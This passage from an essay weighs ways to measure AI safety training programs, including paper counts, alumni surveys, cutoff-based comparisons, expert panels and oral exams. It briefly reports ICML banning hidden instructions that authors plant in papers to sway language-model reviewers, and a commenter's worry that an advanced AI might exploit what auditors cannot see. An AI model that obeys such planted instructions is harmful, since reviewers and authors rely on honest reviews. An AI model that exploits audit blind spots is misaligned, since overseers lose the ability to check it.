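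Marks agreed that bad metrics are a problem and said he had often told colleagues that such metrics were pulling the field in the wrong direction. But he was proposing one particular measure after long thought, and he wanted Ngo to say what was wrong with it. Another commenter answered that they would hesitate to trust a new model that passed an audit, even if the auditor had found every planted problem, because natural problems may differ from planted ones and an advanced system might exploit whatever the auditors can't see.

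Someone else defended Marks by arguing that alignment is ultimately an engineering goal. Where claims are hard to verify, mainly people who are already good at forming theories get useful feedback from reality, and everyone else has to defer to them. A measure that made claims easier to verify would reduce that deference. This is a good answer to Ngo, whose argument relies on judgement that most newcomers don't yet have.

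None of this is a strong argument for counting papers. Marks's measure at least tests whether a method does something that safety requires, whereas a publication total counts methods whether or not they work. He complains about one bit of feedback, but his objection is to relying on how people receive papers. Ngo's claim is too strong for admissions, where a weak measure can still select people better than a lottery, but it is more plausible when people also use the measure to decide what to work on.

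### What an acceptance still shows

Transformer's article is the broadest recent argument for closer ties with academia. Ford described a field whose researchers, funders and friends overlap so much that groupthink can be mistaken for truth. Language researchers described newcomers to interpretability who reinvented existing methods because they ignored mainstream venues, a concrete problem that a competent reviewer could catch.

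Yet Ford also reported that peer review works badly in computer science. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Overworked academics increasingly delegate their reviews to ChatGPT. ICML, another leading conference, condemned the practice and also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win a favourable review from a language model.

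In the comments at Transformer, one reader thought the criticism was a few years out of date, since programs now recruit well beyond the old community, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another said that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, and that the rest do work that academics find uninteresting. The figures from extension 5.1 make "most" doubtful, particularly as a peer-reviewed paper may have appeared only at a workshop. And if the rest are doing work that academics find uninteresting, that counts against using acceptances as the measure, because some useful safety work would score nothing. A commenter who runs a training program sided with Ford, saying that the field prizes fast "progress" within existing approaches and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

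AI that lets people write papers with little effort would weaken the signal further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 submissions are sound, and that reviewers accept 60% of the sound ones and 15% of the weak ones. They accept 12 sound papers and 12 weak ones, so half of the accepted papers are sound. If AI triples the number of weak submissions and nothing else changes, reviewers accept 12 sound papers and 36 weak ones, and the sound share falls to a quarter. To get back to half, they would have to accept only 5% of the weak papers, while having far more to read and with some reviewers leaving the reading to a chatbot.

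AI may also help people do more sound research, which would offset some of this. But even a sound paper would then reveal less about the fellow whose name is on it. Lermen observed that AI can now do much of the implementation in research, and he thinks this makes understanding the problem more important than ever. A publication used to show that somebody could run the experiments and spend weeks writing them up. Employers and grantmakers will increasingly have to question fellows directly to find out what they understand.

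## What would measure these programs better?

A publication total does not show whether fellows would have published anyway or whether their publications were worth having. Most proposals for better measurement address the first question.

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the published results of 17 programs, including MATS, Apart Research, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, said 25% of its graduates got "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted.

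ML4Good, another training organisation, said the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment it had previously shown only to a funder. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group, which ML4Good hopes to add for its next cohort.

### What alumni and outsiders have reported

MATS was among the more open programs in the audit, mainly because of *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024). MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a LessWrong post. The share among all alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those who didn't reply had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

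The survey also asked what MATS had changed. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. MATS reported these as one figure, although they are very different answers. 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These answers may overlap with the 78%. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in 2026 that an updated analysis was under way.

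Thomas-Walters also highlighted that 30% of the alumni would have attended without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without MATS, so the survey may partly measure whom MATS selects. This is a fair worry, but being willing to work unpaid doesn't get anyone a mentor, and 72% of the alumni considered mentorship a significant part of the program's value or the most valuable part.

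AI Safety Camp was the only program in the audit to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Its organisers paid $10,000 to Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) traced 101 participants from three online camps. Excluding work from the camp project, 21 had AI publications after the camp and none before. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal, which is 1.6% of all participants if no non-respondent would have agreed.

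The possible answers therefore ran from under 2% to 21%. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. They acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety who might have become researchers without it. Although they were outside assessors, they decided that research quality was too hard to judge and identified new researchers by their publications, the same proxy that the programs use.

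Kidd objected that MATS mostly speeds up people who would have entered the field anyway, so a count of converts would miss much of what it does. Thomas-Walters later replied that this makes measurement easier, because an evaluator can compare how soon people get their first job.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Her main proposal is a regression discontinuity design, a study that compares people just above and just below a cutoff to estimate the effect of admission. A program would use its old application scores to find the cutoff for offers. An analyst would then check LinkedIn and conference proceedings to see which applicants on either side of it were working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. Publication would be a secondary outcome. Applicants wouldn't have to answer a survey, but the program would need their consent or a documented legal basis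 for using their data this way.

Higher-scoring applicants tend to do better whether or not they get in. The analyst therefore fits one line relating scores to outcomes below the cutoff and another above it, and estimates the effect of admission as the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the people who narrowly got in have safety jobs, compared with 45% of those who narrowly missed. If the trend in scores accounts for 5 points of that 15-point difference, admission accounts for about 10.

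Thomas-Walters argues that the order of applicants close to a cutoff is nearly random. Her evidence comes from one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) compares how promising each had seemed to that researcher at a first meeting with how promising they seemed later. On a ten-point scale, the mean change was only 0.05, but the standard deviation was 1.37. Individual ratings often changed by a point or more, and most had started between 5 and 8. The two people who ended up highest had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

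This is weak evidence about application scores, because the researcher was recalling old impressions. MATS's finding that applications explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' ratings is more relevant. In any case, the design requires that nothing else affecting people's careers changes abruptly at the cutoff. The order doesn't need to be random, because the fitted lines account for the trend.

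Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff would be awkward at MATS. For cohort 10.0, MATS used a composite score to choose about 600 applicants for mentors to review, but mentors almost never ranked anyone from the bottom of that group. People just above the score cutoff had nearly the same chance of a place as people just below it, so comparing them would reveal little about what MATS does for its fellows. The useful cutoffs are in the mentors' own ranked lists, which produced about 120 offers and a waiting list of about 63. For each mentor, an analyst could compare the last people offered places with the first people on the waiting list, then combine the results across mentors.

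Some near-miss applicants will reapply successfully or join another fellowship. The study would then estimate how much MATS adds beyond applicants' next best option, which is a harder test than comparing it with no program.

### How many people a study would need

Comparing two equal groups requires at least about 15.7 / *d*² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. (The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)².) The middle column shows what each effect size means for an outcome that about half of people achieve, such as having a safety job.

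| Effect in standard deviations | Difference in percentage points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | about 6,300 |

With 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list, MATS could detect an effect as small as about 0.44 standard deviations, or 22 percentage points. Three cohorts of that size would lower this to about 0.25, or 13 points. A discontinuity design needs more people than these figures suggest, because it has to separate the jump at the cutoff from the trend in scores.

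Thomas-Walters therefore wants programs to pool their data, although this would not show which of them works. Even with pooled data, detecting an effect of 0.05 would take roughly three years of fellows from every research program in the field, at the 2026 rate, and an equal number of near-miss applicants.

One commenter worried that a small study would find no effect and persuade funders that the programs don't work. Another pointed out that the funders would be misreading the result. To conclude that a program has little effect, an analyst has to show that the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

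### Would a lottery be better?

A commenter with a background in global health wanted stronger evidence than any retrospective study could give, and suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round and follow both those it accepted and those it rejected. Kidd replied that there may be only a few years until AI matches people at most tasks, so every cohort matters. Mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them take anyone else. The most important results, such as new organisations and important research, take another 6 to 18 months to appear.

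These are reasonable objections to a lottery, although limiting it to applicants a mentor can't choose between would avoid some of them. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, they mostly don't apply to her design, which doesn't change how applicants are selected and can use cohorts whose eighteen months have already passed.

A different weakness of the retrospective design is that a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were flattering. Commenters suggested publicly registering the method and the outcomes to be measured before anyone sees the data, and having the outcomes recorded by someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted.

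A harder objection is that a few people may account for most of a program's impact. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programs said that a cohort of 15 exists mostly for its best three, and that nobody comparable to those three is ever rejected. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make more difference to people near the cutoff.

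She is probably right about jobs. She is less convincing about new organisations, since the founder of Apollo Research told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the program. One such case could outweigh everything that happens at the cutoff. She accepts that her design is better for deciding whether a program should admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether it should exist. Her evidence about noisy ratings also both supports and weakens her case. If selectors can't rank people well, some future outstanding researchers will be near the cutoff, and a single one could greatly change any measure of research value.

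### Judging the work as well as counting it

Suppose somebody ran the study well and found that MATS raised the share of applicants who publish by 15 percentage points. Donors would know that MATS caused publications, but they wouldn't know whether the publications were any good. A program that coached its fellows to split one result into three papers could do well in the same study. A more credible number might also bring in more money, which would give programs a stronger reason to aim at it.

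Job counts have similar problems. A full-time job in AI safety may not involve useful work. A MATS fellow with a twelve-month extension could also still be funded by MATS eighteen months after being accepted, or have only just stopped.

A placement also adds little to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire a program's graduate, who the other finalists were and what the managers would have done if the graduate hadn't applied. She found only one organisation that comes close to this, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 placements of people the employer hadn't otherwise been considering. MATS has interviewed hiring managers and funders about what talent the field needs, but it calls the result a synthesis of impressions.

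Asking employers takes little effort, and it could also show how much searching a program saves them, which is a benefit even when the same people would have found jobs anyway. But managers who have just hired someone will tend to think they chose well, and those who rely on a program for candidates have a reason to praise it. Many managers will also have chosen the person partly for their papers.

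### Expert panels

Kidd floated the idea of having a panel of experts assess fellows' work at the end of a program. If experts agree on what is excellent, a panel could recognise one excellent project among many forgettable ones, which a count can't do.

AI safety researchers may not agree much on which research proposals are better. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten of them scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. At first, their preferences between proposals matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, close to chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% among the judgements they felt strongly confident about. It was 83% when a confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, but that figure comes from only 19 comparisons.

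A finished project gives a panel more to go on than a proposal, so its judges might agree more. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers had two and a half hours for each batch of 15 proposals, including discussion. At that pace, having four judges review each of 120 projects would take 80 person-hours. Reading finished work would take longer, but the total would still be small for a three-month program.

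But fellows would learn what the panel liked, and a panel drawn from the same small community would share that community's blind spots. A panel that looked only at results would also mark down someone like Wentworth's Alice, who had learned a lot but had no results to show. The panel would have to ask what she had learned and whether she was right to stop.

Mentors already judge fellows and see far more of their work than a panel would, but their ratings have problems too. MATS found that the scores mentors give for four separate qualities mostly rose and fell together, probably because a mentor who likes a fellow marks everything up. Kidd said in 2025 that ratings had consistently risen, but MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0. The ratings alone can't show whether fellows stayed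 about as good as before or mentors were grading them against a rising standard.

### Tests of understanding

Oliver Habryka complained that half of MATS participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. A program could test fellows on this at the start and end, which would also give them a reason to study it. According to someone who runs a course on AI safety strategy, MATS once tried a strategy curriculum, but fellows said they had come to do research.

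Written tests are now easy to cheat on with AI. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants took an exercise in evaluating a hypothetical research direction. Reviewers flagged 24 for misusing AI, and those 24 averaged 64.2, compared with 64.4 for the top tier and 53.2 for applicants who met expectations. Mentors later ranked only three of the 24, so the flags worked for the people who were caught, but nobody knows how many others misused AI undetected.

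A test can also measure the wrong ability. MATS found across three cohorts that coding test scores predicted who got in but had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This is partly expected because most low scorers never became fellows, but MATS's analyst recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

A spoken examination would be harder to fake. An examiner could ask why a fellow chose a problem, what result would have changed their mind and what they would try next. Fellows could still rehearse answers they knew their examiners favoured, and a clear speaker might outscore a better researcher. But unlike a paper count, an examination could give credit to a fellow who abandoned a hard problem for good reasons.

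### Publishing what funders know

Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. He argued that its evaluations might be better than an independent analyst's, because judging these programs takes detailed technical and strategic knowledge that few people have. His critics answered that understanding AI safety and evaluating programs are separate skills, and that outsiders can't check an evaluation they haven't seen. One commenter, who has tried to estimate programs' cost-effectiveness for Manifund, wished Coefficient would publish its analyses of grants above $10 million.

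Publishing Coefficient's evaluations would let others see whether it looks beyond jobs and papers, and whether its past predictions came true. But programs might also learn exactly what wins a grant and produce more of it. Coefficient could reduce that risk by publishing each evaluation only after the grant has ended, and by reading a varying sample of fellows' work in detail, so that programs couldn't prepare for the review.

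### Leaving fellows alone

Around November 2025, Richard Ngo described a trial in which he chose MATS fellows who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole program, but he had no result to report. One person without a technical background who had considered applying to MATS said that mentors willing to allow this were very hard to find.

Applicants could learn to say that they don't care about output, and some fellows would waste the time. It would also be hard to tell whether the experiment had worked. Judging these fellows by their papers at the end would defeat its purpose, so someone would have to read their work two or three years later and compare it with that of similar fellows who had been expected to publish. Until then, only the mentor, who also chose the fellow, could tell whether the fellow was thinking or wasting time.
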